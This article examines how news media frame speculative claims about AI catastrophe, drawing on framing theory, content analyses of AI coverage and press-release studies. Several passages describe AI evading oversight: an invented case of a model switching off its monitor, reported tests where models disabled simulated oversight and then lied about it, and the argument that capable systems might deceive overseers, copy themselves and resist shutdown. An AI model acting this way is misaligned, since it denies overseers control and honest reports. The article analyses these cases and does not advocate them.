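# How Journalism Frames Speculative Claims About AI Risk, and Why Some Framings Spread

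## News frames and speculative claims about AI

Newspapers, broadcasters and websites cover harm that artificial intelligence does or might do. Some of that harm is observable now, such as recruitment software that reproduces sexist bias. Other stories report claims about machines that nobody has built yet, for instance that they could escape human control and kill everyone. These claims are speculative because present observation cannot settle them, and they rest on argument, extrapolation or expert judgement. The most serious of these claims are about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

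Speculative claims about AI risk reach the public in many forms, from surveys of researchers to Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 2026. At the end of May 2023, leading figures in the field, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed one of the shortest, a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Columbia Journalism Review article *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), the signatories stopped at twenty-two words because they did not agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Journalists who wanted to explain the danger therefore had to look elsewhere for how and why it might arise. Communication researchers study how journalists present such claims, which they call framing.

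### What a frame is

In *Framing*, the political scientist Robert Entman (1993) gave an often-cited definition of framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular view of it. Frames have four functions: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as a problem caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression, and offered American support for the other side as the remedy.

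An invented case shows the same four functions at work on AI. Suppose that a company called Larkmoor tests its new model a hundred times. Staff tell the model to finish a job at any cost, and in three of the hundred runs it switches off a program that monitors it. One newspaper prints this:

> Larkmoor has admitted that an AI it built shut down its own monitoring software, as laboratories race to release ever stronger systems. Critics called the race a gamble with other people's lives and demanded a halt until government inspectors have examined the model.

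Another prints this:

> Larkmoor, which is looking for new investors, has announced that its AI switched off a monitor in three of a hundred trials, after staff ordered it to finish the job at any cost. Academics called the announcement a publicity stunt and asked that outsiders check such tests before companies publicise them.

In the alarmed version, the problem is a machine that escapes supervision, the cause is a race between laboratories, the judgement is that the racers are reckless, and the remedy is a halt. In the suspicious version, the problem is a misleading announcement, the cause is Larkmoor's need for money, the judgement is that the company is manipulating the public, and the remedy is outside checking. Neither version contains a false sentence, but readers of the alarmed one don't learn about the order to finish at any cost or the ninety-seven runs in which the monitor stayed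 on, and readers of the suspicious one don't learn about a race. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a text includes.

A text need not perform all four functions. The 2023 statement includes a problem, a comparison with nuclear war that conveys its gravity, and a call to make it a priority, but no cause. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, offered a rival frame within days. In a tweet that CJR quotes, she accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias.

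Including a dissenting view does not necessarily change a story's frame. Entman argued that reporters can follow the rules of objectivity while only scattering opposing facts through a story, without challenging its dominant frame. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) give an example from CNN in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*. The story's theme was that AI may diagnose disease as well as doctors do. An expert's objection that the real news was the shoddy standard of the evaluations appeared only at the end.

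An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, provides some of the best evidence that presentation alone can change people's choices. Subjects had to choose a response to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent took the certain option. Other subjects saw the same options described as deaths, with either 400 people certain to die or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them took the certain option.

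News stories seldom differ only in wording. The two Larkmoor stories, for example, contain different facts. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) object that if a change of content counts as framing, the term covers most of what used to be called persuasion. Research on AI news has nonetheless used the looser sense. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, an analysis of 3,098 articles from four outlets, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) define framing as emphasis on some elements of a story above others. That is probably the only workable sense for news, but it means that the disease experiment alone cannot show that emphasis in a newspaper shifts opinion to a similar degree.

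People still disagree about how to frame AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined text analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, and found three recurring disputes. These concern whether engineers design AI's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge from scale, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow AI development or speed it up. Writing that a machine "wanted" to escape frames it as something like a mind, which is one side of the second dispute.

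### How a claim becomes news

Agenda-setting is the link between how much the media emphasize an issue and how important audiences think it is. For Scheufele and Tewksbury, agenda-setting affects whether people think about an issue, and framing affects how they understand it. Agenda-setting is supposed to work by making an issue easier to recall through repeated coverage (accessibility), and framing by persuading people that one idea bears on another (applicability). A month of front-page stories about AI could move it up a reader's list of worries without changing whom the reader blames. The *Newsweek* headline "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century", which CJR mentions, invites readers to apply to AI what they already believe about nuclear weapons. Some scholars reject the division and treat framing as a refined form of agenda-setting, in which the media make an issue's attributes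 more salient.

Journalists choose stories partly by news values, their working criteria for what is worth running. In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) coded 711 leading stories from ten British newspapers published in November 2014. They found bad news in 442 stories, surprise in 345 and entertainment in 332; a story could count under more than one heading. Their resulting list of fifteen news values also includes conflict, magnitude, the power elite, exclusivity, good news and "shareability". A warning of extinction from the head of an AI company fits four or five of these values, and a promise that AI will cure a disease also fits several. A modest probability of something happening decades from now, stated with conditions, fits very few.

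Harcup and O'Neill acknowledge that the counts have limits. Researchers cannot tell from published stories whether an editor chose an event because it was bad news or the writer made it sound bad afterwards. Luck, deadlines and press releases also affect what runs. The sample contains no rejected stories, so researchers cannot use it to measure how much good news editors turned down.

Reporters may not see the headline before their article is published. Craig Silverman writes in CJR that print journalists routinely tell angry sources that editors write the headlines and reporters rarely see them in advance. HeraldNet's *A few words about headline writing* attributes this mostly to timing, because newspaper editors write the headline only when they assemble the page and know where the story will go. Practice varies, and *The anatomy of an NPR headline* (Castillo, 2025) explains that reporters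 on one news desk at NPR, the American public broadcaster, draft a headline and settle the final wording with their editor. But Castillo also notes that a headline usually communicates a single idea, however much the article contains. A speculative claim with a probability, a condition and a date has too many parts to fit, and the qualifications are the obvious ones to drop.

Silverman's examples include a headline in *The Australian*, "Bank bonuses OK: Hockey". The politician Joe Hockey had only questioned whether the G20 should regulate bankers' pay, which he thought was a matter for shareholders. The article made that clear, so any complaint about "the story" would have been about the headline, which the reporter didn't write.

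### The argument for AI catastrophe

Most warnings of AI catastrophe rest on one argument. AI companies have strong incentives to build systems that can make and carry out plans, and that outperform people at work such as research, strategy and persuasion. Developers cannot fully predict or control what goals a system acquires in training. In one small experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. A far more capable system with an unintended goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. It might deceive its overseers, copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to stop it. If enough such systems succeeded, humanity could permanently lose control of its future and might not survive.

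In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) breaks the argument for existential risk from AI into six premises: highly capable AI systems become feasible; people have strong incentives to build them; safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; some unsafe ones seek power in damaging ways; this power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity; and that outcome is an existential catastrophe. The argument strictly requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, not superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.

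The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for loss of control: AI must have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three. Some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Carlsmith concedes that a popular analogy, which compares humans' position relative to AI with chimpanzees' position relative to humans, is "far from airtight", since chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution and people do steer the making of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes cases in which people passively cede control, with no machine working against them.

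### Four kinds of speculative claim

Claims that draw on this argument come in different kinds, and a reporter can go wrong with each in its own way.

A personal probability is one person's degree of belief. In AI circles, a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is informally called their p(doom). In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070, through the six steps above, at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps hold, so the overall figure is the product of the six probabilities. If each is 60 per cent, the product is just under 5 per cent, so someone can think every step more likely than not and still think the conclusion unlikely. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable".

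Survey results summarise many such beliefs. They are evidence of what the respondents think, and they depend on who received the questions, who replied, how the questions were worded and which average is reported. If nine people answer 1 per cent and the tenth answers 50 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is nearly 6 per cent.

A scenario is a story about how events could unfold, and it may include no numerical estimate. Its author may offer it as a forecast, a warning or an aid to planning. Detail makes a scenario vivid, but each added detail can only lower the chance that all of it comes true.

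The last kind, extrapolation from an experiment, starts with something researchers observed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The speculative part is whether stronger systems would do the same in the real world without such an instruction.

### A test for distortion

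Every news report of a speculative claim about AI has a frame, because every report selects what to include. A report distorts the claim only when it misstates what the source claimed. Detecting distortion requires comparing the report with the source on five points: who makes the claim, how probable the outcome is said to be, under what conditions, by when, and what the machine is said to intend. The table applies this comparison to Carlsmith's estimate, using invented distortions in both directions.

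| Point | Carlsmith's claim | Alarming distortion | Dismissive distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | One researcher, giving a subjective estimate | "Scientists warn" | "Tech bosses claim" |
| Probability | About 5%, later above 10% | "AI is on course to end human rule" | "Researcher rules out AI takeover" |
| Conditions | All six premises hold | None given | "If machines become conscious" |
| Date | By 2070 | "Within years" | "In some far-off century" |
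| Intent | Seeks power because its objectives are faulty | "AI that hates us" | "A software glitch" |

Dismissive framings deserve as much attention as alarming ones. None of Carlsmith's premises mentions consciousness, so a reporter who adds that condition makes the claim easier to ridicule. Calling the risk a "glitch" leaves out Carlsmith's worry about systems that, unlike a crashed plane or a melted reactor, would actively work against attempts to stop them. The headline "Expert gives humanity 95 per cent chance of surviving AI" is misleading even though the arithmetic is correct. It implies that the estimate covers every kind of AI catastrophe at any time, when it covers only one kind before 2070.

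Research on science news supports checking for distortion in both directions. *A Question of Accuracy*, an analysis of how the media cover research on hazards, found that most reports introduced some error of omission, emphasis or fact. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired about 800 findings from scientific papers with the same findings in news stories or tweets, and had graduates in the relevant fields label each version. The level of certainty changed in 60 per cent of pairs, rising in about a third of all pairs and falling in over a quarter. Those shares probably exceed the rate in ordinary science news, because the researchers had removed pairs in which the report almost repeated the paper. The labellers also agreed only weakly about certainty, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect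 agreement. Dates and percentages are easier to compare than tone, so answers to the five questions should be less subjective, though intent will often remain a matter of judgement.

None of this settles whether a claim is true. An outlet can accurately report a baseless prediction about AI or garble a sound one, and headlines on other subjects show both problems. In 1948 the *Chicago Tribune* announced "Dewey Defeats Truman" when Truman had won. HeraldNet points out that the headline accurately summarised the story, which was wrong. By contrast, a headline misrepresented the research of Robert Cummins, an Australian professor who found that young adults' sense of wellbeing stayed high even after three drinks. Cummins did not think this was a good thing, but Silverman recounts that the *West Australian* ran the headline "Professor sees positive side of binge drinking".

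Judging a report against its source also keeps the verdict from depending on the judge's own opinion of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* presents a checklist drawn from more than 50 articles, and several of its entries concern what AI can do. The first pitfall is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they may soon do so. In 2022 that was a fair complaint about a story on grading software. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a journalist who avoided the pitfall today would sometimes get the facts wrong.

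## How much coverage concerns AI catastrophe, and in what tone

Existential risk took up a small share of AI news up to 2024, and before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, coverage was favourable more often than critical. These findings come from content analysis, in which researchers code a sample of texts by fixed rules and count themes, tones or sources. They mostly contradict the common complaint that the press mostly sells doom. CJR collected several alarming headlines from the months after ChatGPT's release, including one in which the "Godfather of AI" warned that AI "could kill humans", but such examples can't show how common these headlines are. British headlines from early 2023 come closest to fitting the complaint, though many of those concerned jobs and other harms short of extinction.

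### Existential risk beside other harms

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most direct count. The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from free news sites in 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify the 16,312 articles that reported actual or possible harm from AI and to summarise each harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The table shows the six categories that GPT-4o sorted accurately enough for the researchers to report results. An article that mentions several harms can count in several rows.

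| Category | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

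The 7.2 per cent for existential risk is a share of only the articles that report harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or just under 3 per cent of the 42,853 the researchers collected.

These figures are rough. In each of the six categories, GPT-4o found at least 70 per cent of the cases that human coders had marked, but in some categories more than a third of the labels it assigned did not match the humans' choice. With errors that large, the true share for existential risk could be nearer 5 or 10 per cent, which is still far below the share for societal harms. The figures also count an article with one sentence about extinction near the end the same as a cover story on the subject, and they do not account for readership.

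Existential risk featured most in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 per cent of articles reporting harm, against 6.7 per cent in North America. Africa had the lowest share. Allaham and colleagues compared outlets by politics using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles about AI harms, and left-wing outlets in 6.8 per cent. Left-wing outlets mentioned environmental harm more often, in 2.4 per cent of these articles against 0.7 per cent for right-wing outlets. In Oceania the right-wing figure for existential risk reached 23.1 per cent, but it is unreliable because right-wing outlets there contributed so few articles.

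A second study by the same team shows how much such results depend on the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classified 12,385 articles reporting harm, from the same period, in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, this time using the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. Existential risk is not one of the seven. The nearest category, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", appeared in 21.4 per cent of the Israeli articles and 20.0 per cent of the American ones, the two highest figures.

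That 20 per cent greatly overstates the share of doom in American coverage, because the category also includes software that works poorly. Within it, left-wing American outlets wrote about weak systems, including the complaint that ChatGPT lacks "a real moral compass" and relies on guardrails that users can easily break. Right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. Both studies therefore suggest that the right pays more attention to catastrophe, although the second gives examples of this but no separate count.

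Even on the American right, the main worry was malicious use of AI rather than catastrophe. Malicious use featured in 43.1 per cent of right-wing articles reporting harm, and typical stories accused the government of trying to make AI "woke". Left-wing outlets also covered malicious use heavily (36.2 per cent), but worried about AI spreading far-right content. Coverage also differed between countries, by more than chance would explain in every category except privacy and security. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6 per cent of South African articles, 37.3 per cent of American ones and 25.1 per cent of Israeli ones, while malicious use ranged from 31.1 per cent in the United States to 38.6 per cent in Australia.

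### Tone before ChatGPT

Nguyen and Hekman cover the longest period before ChatGPT. They analysed 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and two technology outlets, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. They used software to group the articles by vocabulary into fourteen clusters, which they treated as frames. The largest were "Robots in Culture", with 691 articles, and "A.I. & Research", with 564. Coverage nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then declined. It also became more critical, and the number of articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

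Nguyen and Hekman searched the articles for words associated with four risks and found references to biased data in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cyber-crime or cyber-war in 621 and disinformation in 279. They did not search for extinction, so these counts can't show how often the four outlets raised it. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, add that the clusters are largely topics rather than frames. A label such as "A.I. & Healthcare" serves none of the four functions Entman assigns to a frame.

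*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers fewer articles in much more detail. Three graduate students coded 208 articles for 40 variables. The articles appeared in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, and all had AI in the title or first paragraph. Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. Costs dominated in half of the *Post*'s articles, 43 per cent of the *Times*'s and 27 per cent of the *Journal*'s.

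Only "a few articles" in this sample mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five mentioned massive job losses, a standard fear of the previous decade. By far the most common criticism, in 53 per cent of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Ninety per cent of the articles dealt mainly with the present, which left little room for predictions of catastrophe. Of the five that dealt mainly with the future, four stressed benefits.

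The tone also depended on whom a reporter quoted. When the only people quoted had a stake in the product, 71 per cent of articles were mainly positive, compared with 12 per cent of articles that quoted nobody with a stake.

Vicsek and colleagues found more disappointment than excitement. A *New York Times* article, for example, presented IBM's Watson system as a lesson in "technological hype and hubris", and other articles advised readers to lower their expectations. The sample ended five months before ChatGPT came out. With hindsight, some of this coverage expected too little of AI, a possibility that complaints about doom and hype tend to leave out.

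### More articles and darker headlines

Coverage grew after the launch. Vicsek and colleagues found few articles mainly about AI in the three American dailies before 2016. The number peaked in 2019, declined, and then rose steeply in 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues found a tenfold increase on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. They chose these sites because earlier research had relied heavily on *The New York Times*, which many people cannot read without paying.

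Their sample contains 5,846 articles from the six months on either side of the launch. Software labelled the kind of situation described in each of the 49,120 sentences that mention AI, along with AI's part in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for instance, it would mark a warning, a speaker and a topic. After the launch, sentences about AI had more to do with danger and risk, and the kinds of threat changed. Experts and political leaders also became more central. One weakness is that the software considered only sentences that name AI, so if a reporter answered a warning in the next sentence and called the technology "it", the analysis missed the answer.

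The gloomiest result comes from Britain. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, read 671 headlines about AI from British news outlets between 1 January and 30 May 2023 and grouped them by theme. The largest theme was "Impending Danger", with 248 headlines, or 37 per cent. Another 173, or 26 per cent, explained what AI is or described a new product, and only a minority presented AI as useful. The total number of headlines per month rose fivefold between January and May.

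"Impending Danger" is a broad theme, however. Its examples include a headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", one about robots taking people's jobs, and one quoting a company boss on "significant harm" without specifying who would suffer it. The theme's 37 per cent share is therefore an upper limit on the share of headlines about extinction, and the true figure is probably much lower. Roe and Perkins saw no difference between left-wing and right-wing newspapers in their use of the theme.

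Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, compared AI headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch, using one national and one regional newspaper each from Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. They found 273 headlines about AI between June and November 2022 and 1,409 in the following six months. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in both periods, but the positive share fell by about 26 per cent and the negative share rose by about 59 per cent.

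Sanguinetti and Palomo also scored each headline for "AI anxiety", which they define as portraying AI as an alien force outside human control. The score combines nine features. Some concern the subject, such as mentions of AI escaping control or replacing people. Others concern grammar and style, such as the future tense, a lack of named people and places, and verbs for human actions with AI as their subject. Even a cheerful headline, such as the invented "ChatGPT writes a poem for the King", would gain points for its verb. The nine features are only loosely related, with a reliability score of 0.587 out of 1, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

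The average anxiety score of headlines rose by 10.6 per cent after the launch. It fell by 6.8 per cent in the national newspapers but rose by 61.4 per cent in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo attribute the regional increase to newsrooms that took up the subject suddenly and without much expertise. A change in the mix of newspapers probably exaggerated this increase. *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the lowest anxiety score of the ten newspapers, supplied roughly three-quarters of the regional headlines before the launch but only about a third afterwards, as papers with higher scores began to write about AI. The four regional newspapers with individually reported results had increases of 16 to 59 per cent, all smaller than the increase for the group.

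The samples used by Ryazanov and colleagues, Roe and Perkins, and Sanguinetti and Palomo all end on 30 or 31 May 2023, just as leading figures in the field published a one-sentence statement on extinction. They therefore miss almost all the coverage that followed it. The 27-country study includes that period, but existential risk still accounts for only 7 per cent of its articles about harm.

### Why the studies disagree

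Much of the disagreement about tone corresponds to when the news was published. Researchers who found a favourable tone mostly sampled news from before ChatGPT, and those who found alarm sampled news from after it. But Vicsek and colleagues point out that there were so many articles after the launch that most researchers turned to headlines or parts of articles. Comparing 208 full articles from 2021 and 2022 with 671 headlines from 2023 therefore mixes a difference in date with a difference in the kind of text. Editors write headlines partly to win clicks, so a balanced article can easily appear under an alarming headline.

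Two of the studies help separate the effects because each compares the same kind of text before and after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov and colleagues used sentences from whole articles, while Sanguinetti and Palomo used headlines. Both found that coverage became darker, so the change is probably real and not just a result of studying headlines, though neither study shows that ChatGPT caused it. Country also matters. The three highest anxiety scores belonged to English-language newspapers, two of them British, which suggests that Roe and Perkins sampled one of the more anxious national presses.

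The coding method can reverse a result, as Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) showed in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*. They studied eight newspapers, a quality paper and a tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The articles dated from 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022, less than two weeks before ChatGPT's release. Eleven trained coders coded 1,588 articles, recording every frame, who put it forward and, where the frame allowed, whether it favoured AI. Software then sorted the coverage by vocabulary and sentiment.

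Progress, meaning AI's practical effects on everyday life, for better or worse, was the most common frame, making up 35.5 per cent of frames coded by hand and 29.6 per cent of those coded by software. But the human coders classed most instances of it as favourable and the software classed most as unfavourable, and the same happened with the economic consequences frame. Zai and colleagues blame the software's limited ability to interpret context. A headline that Sanguinetti and Palomo quote from *El País* shows the difficulty: "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women". It is arguably good news, but it contains the negative words "cancer" and "poorest".

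When people and software disagree about tone, people are more reliable because they can tell what a sentence is about. Nguyen and Hekman also measured tone with software, so their finding that criticism grew before 2021 calls for some caution. This problem matters less when measuring the share of articles on existential risk, which requires recognising a subject rather than judging tone.

### What counts as hype

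People disagree about whether the press hypes AI partly because they define hype differently. Vicsek and colleagues call coverage hype only if it contains grand, enthusiastic promises and the amount of coverage rises, so a prediction of extinction does not count, however wild it is. The newspapers they studied did not meet that standard in 2021 and 2022. There were fewer articles than in 2019, and most contained no extravagant promises. Those that did usually confined them to a sentence or two linked to people developing the product.

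Other writers count fear as hype, as well as praise. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) complained of a "strange synergy" between people who exaggerate AI's abilities and people who spread fear about those exaggerated abilities. Its example was a *TIME* cover story arguing that AIs able to improve themselves without human help could "potentially wipe out humanity". Criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology is sometimes called criti-hype. Zai and colleagues likewise treated salvation and doom as one frame, which they called "boon and bane". Techdirt would count the *TIME* story as hype and Vicsek and colleagues would not, even if they agreed about what it said.

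The broader definition requires researchers to decide what AI can do, or will be able to do, before they can call a warning exaggerated. Sanguinetti and Palomo's main example of anxiety is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's description of AI as an "alien intelligence" that might destroy civilisation, and they regard such descriptions as misconceptions about the technology. They may be right, but a score based on that view measures the press's agreement with the researchers as well as its tone. Researchers can count how many articles mention extinction without making that judgement.

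João Magalhães and Rik Smit describe the coverage differently. They examined *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with AI but also a good deal of tension and doubt. The recurring theme was "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will certainly transform society but nobody knows how. All three newspapers showed governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over the outcome, and all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. The university doesn't say how often each theme occurred, so the findings can't be compared with the percentages from other studies.

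Magalhães still criticises the newspapers. He argues that presenting AI as inevitable has served large technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist how those companies develop and introduce it. The point applies to alarming stories as much as to admiring ones. A report that superintelligence is coming and may kill everyone can leave readers with the same impression as an advertisement, that nobody could decide not to build it. A call for a halt, like the one in the alarmed version of the Larkmoor story, at least presents building it as a choice.

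Some scholars still consider hype the right word. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), which introduces a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, describes AI hype as a pervasive system with roots in journalism's norms, the algorithms of digital media and the promises of a technological elite. This claim is about the whole media system and does not imply that most articles exaggerate, so counting excited sentences in three newspapers could not refute it. Counts can test the narrower claim that newspapers mostly print extravagant promises, and that claim was false for the American dailies of 2021 and 2022.

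This evidence is getting old. Even *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, one of the larger recent studies, uses 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024. It found that descriptions of AI as having a mind were present but not dominant, and varied more between outlets than between regions. No content analysis of news from late 2025 or 2026 has turned up. The share of articles about AI harm that concern existential risk may now be much higher than 7 per cent, or lower. No published count includes the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

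## Who supplies the warnings to journalists

Journalists get nearly all their warnings of AI catastrophe from AI companies and their former employees, campaign groups and academics, who usually also supply a quotable text and someone to interview. Media researchers call this material an information subsidy because it saves a newsroom part of the cost of producing a story. Some critics believe that AI companies spread alarm to sell their products, and others believe that rich donors pay for it.

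### Routes into the newsroom

AI companies publish many of the warnings. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, released "When AI Builds Itself", a report on AI systems that could design their own successors. In a *New York Times* op-ed, quoted at length in West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport described how people seized on a passage that seemed to call for a worldwide pause. Anthropic had favoured a slowdown only "if it were possible", and expected to keep going for as long as less cautious developers did. Company texts often contain such qualifications. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out the dangers of AI but also warns against "doomerism", which includes the belief that doom is inevitable.

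Campaign groups organise open letters, which give reporters a short text and a list of famous names. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks, hosted an open letter calling for a moratorium on more powerful systems. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, signed it.

Books have carried the same message for longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title could run unedited as a headline.

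Departing employees offer journalists inside knowledge and a personal story. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Jacob Coxon, a much more junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's claims came from because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. In the same month as Coxon's resignation, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." An obvious follow-up would have been to ask what the number was based on. People who build AI systems know a great deal about what those systems can do today, but they have less authority on how governments,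 rival companies and later systems will behave over ten years.

### Exaggeration before the story reaches a journalist

When a news story exaggerates, either the journalist or the source may be responsible. The best evidence about which is more often responsible comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the research papers behind them, and 668 resulting news stories. It counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper by giving readers more direct advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying a finding about animals or cells to humans.

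Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015 and published the results under the same title. The table shows the 2011 results, with the replication's odds ratios in the last column. Each row covers one kind of exaggeration and includes only material in which it could occur.

| Exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after an accurate release | Odds ratio | Odds ratio in the replication |
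|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Correlation as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 | 23.7 |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 | 26.5 |

When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 per cent of stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it had not. That makes exaggeration four and a half times as likely, but the odds ratio is roughly 20, which is easy to misread as 20 times as likely. The ratio compares odds of 81 to 19, or about 4.3 to 1, with odds of about 0.2 to 1.

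The replication found the links for causal claims and animal research again, but not the link for advice. Bratton and colleagues think their definition of exaggerated advice may explain this. If a study linked chocolate to less disease and a press officer added a reminder not to eat too much of it, the coders had to count the reminder as exaggeration.

Neither study proves that press releases cause exaggerated news. A press officer and a journalist might independently exaggerate the same paper in the same way. Journalists also exaggerated some stories whose press releases were accurate. But most of the exaggerated stories in the 2011 sample followed a press release with the same exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who normally approve press releases before the university sends them out.

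Exaggeration did not clearly win more coverage. In 2011, 57 per cent of press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of the others, but chance could explain the gap. However, Bratton and colleagues describe a Dutch study of 129 press releases in which exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to get into the news. Caveats did not visibly reduce coverage in the British sample, although few press releases contained any. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer overstated causal claims in press releases after the 2014 study appeared.

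These findings do not show how much AI news exaggerates. The method compares a press release with a peer-reviewed paper, but a company's report on its own model may be both the research and the publicity for it, and a prediction of extinction has no measured result behind it. The health studies do give a good reason to check press releases against the research they describe. Suppose Larkmoor's technical report fully describes its hundred runs, but its press office announces only "our AI resists human oversight". A newspaper that repeats this word for word has reported the announcement accurately, but only someone who reads the technical report will notice that the announcement leaves out the order to finish at any cost and the ninety-seven uneventful runs.

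### The charge that doom is marketing

Some critics think that AI companies overstate the danger on purpose. The charge draws on the idea of criti-hype, a term introduced in 2021 by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes criti-hype as criticism that "both needs and feeds" hype, and gives the European Union's AI Act as an example. Early drafts dealt with the danger that emotion-reading software could manipulate whole populations, which assumes that the software works extremely well. Campaigners had to turn lawmakers' attention to the harm it was actually doing.

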